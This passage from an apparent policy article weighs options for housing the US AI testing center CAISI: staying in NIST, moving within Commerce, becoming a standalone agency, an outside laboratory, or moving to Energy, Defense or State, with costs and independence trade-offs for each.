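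Car safety shows how regular publication can protect a testing office. The Associated Press points to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the data. The agency belongs to a department run by a political appointee, but car buyers expect its ratings and would notice if they stopped. CAISI publishes too irregularly for a missing report to stand out.

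### Staying in NIST

Transformer does not expect the center to leave NIST soon. The best argument for keeping it there is that companies and other governments already trust NIST to measure things without regulating anyone. The Federation of American Scientists cites NIST's encryption standards as a model for how government tests can win an entire industry's confidence. The center also has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. A move could drive some of them away and force the center to renegotiate its agreements.

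The strongest objection is that NIST is too far from decision-makers. In the Mythos case, even the commerce secretary apparently had limited influence, and the center's director ranked well below him.

The Federation's plan would address this by enlarging the center within the Commerce Department and making its director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. On paper, this would greatly increase the center's influence. But a president would take more interest in who held such a powerful post and might insist on a political ally, and no statute can make a president follow the director's advice.

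### Elsewhere in Commerce, or on its own

The AI Security and Innovation Act would require a study of whether to move the center to a different Commerce Department office or make it a standalone agency within the department. The Great American AI Act draft would have moved the center out of NIST without waiting for a study, and given it the job of licensing auditors.

If the center left NIST but stayed in the Commerce Department, it could report directly to the secretary and work beside the officials who control exports. Those officials might then see its test results before they restricted a model. The main objection is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with a finding that a profitable American product is dangerous. The center already faces this conflict, but NIST's scientific leadership gives it some distance from the secretary's office, which it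 would lose by moving.

A standalone agency could have its own budget account, so Congress would decide its funding directly instead of leaving NIST to divide a lump sum. It could also have a Senate-confirmed director with a fixed term. In theory, this is the best option for independence and permanence.

A very small agency would spend much of its money on administration. At IFP's estimate of about $456,000 per employee, ten lawyers, accountants and other administrators would cost about $4.6 million, nearly half of what CAISI gets from Congress. The agency would also have no cabinet secretary to defend it in budget fights. Legal protection against dismissing its director might not hold. Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025, although the statute allowed a president to remove commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty.

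**An outside laboratory.** *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded research center that the Commerce Department would sponsor and an outside organization would run. CAISI would stay in NIST and help oversee the center.

The laboratory is attractive because it could hire outside federal pay rules. According to the proposal, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times as much or more. Researchers at the laboratory could also publish their work. A small version with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

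The laboratory would take time to set up. NIST's existing cybersecurity research center took about 17 months to go from the first public notice to a signed contract. The Federation acknowledges that such laboratories can suffer from micromanagement or drift from their original mission. The sponsoring department would still set the research goals and decide whether to renew the contract, so the laboratory could face political pressure too, though less directly.

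### Energy, Defense or State

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to another department, according to two people who spoke to Transformer about talks in the House Science Committee.

The Energy Department has the strongest technical case for housing CAISI. Its laboratories have supercomputers, secure buildings and expertise in nuclear weapons, and it already has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. CAISI could examine a model's weights there without first paying for its own secure facility. The main drawback is that officials in a department that guards nuclear secrets might classify results by habit. Much of the center's work is meant for the public, and hospitals and small companies would then learn less about the models they use. The center would also lose its daily contact with NIST's standards experts.

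The Defense Department understands military uses of AI and has far more money than NIST. It also includes the NSA, so moving the center there would put the government's two main groups of model testers in the same department. But companies would have good reason to hesitate to share their models with it. The administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A developer in a similar dispute would be reluctant to give the department a version of its model without safeguards.

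The State Department could take the center's findings straight to other governments and use them in negotiations over common rules for AI. But it has little of the equipment or technical staff needed to test models. Foreign governments might also treat the results as American talking points, especially when the tests found Chinese models inferior to American ones. CAISI already faces that suspicion, and a move to the State Department would make it harder to dispel.
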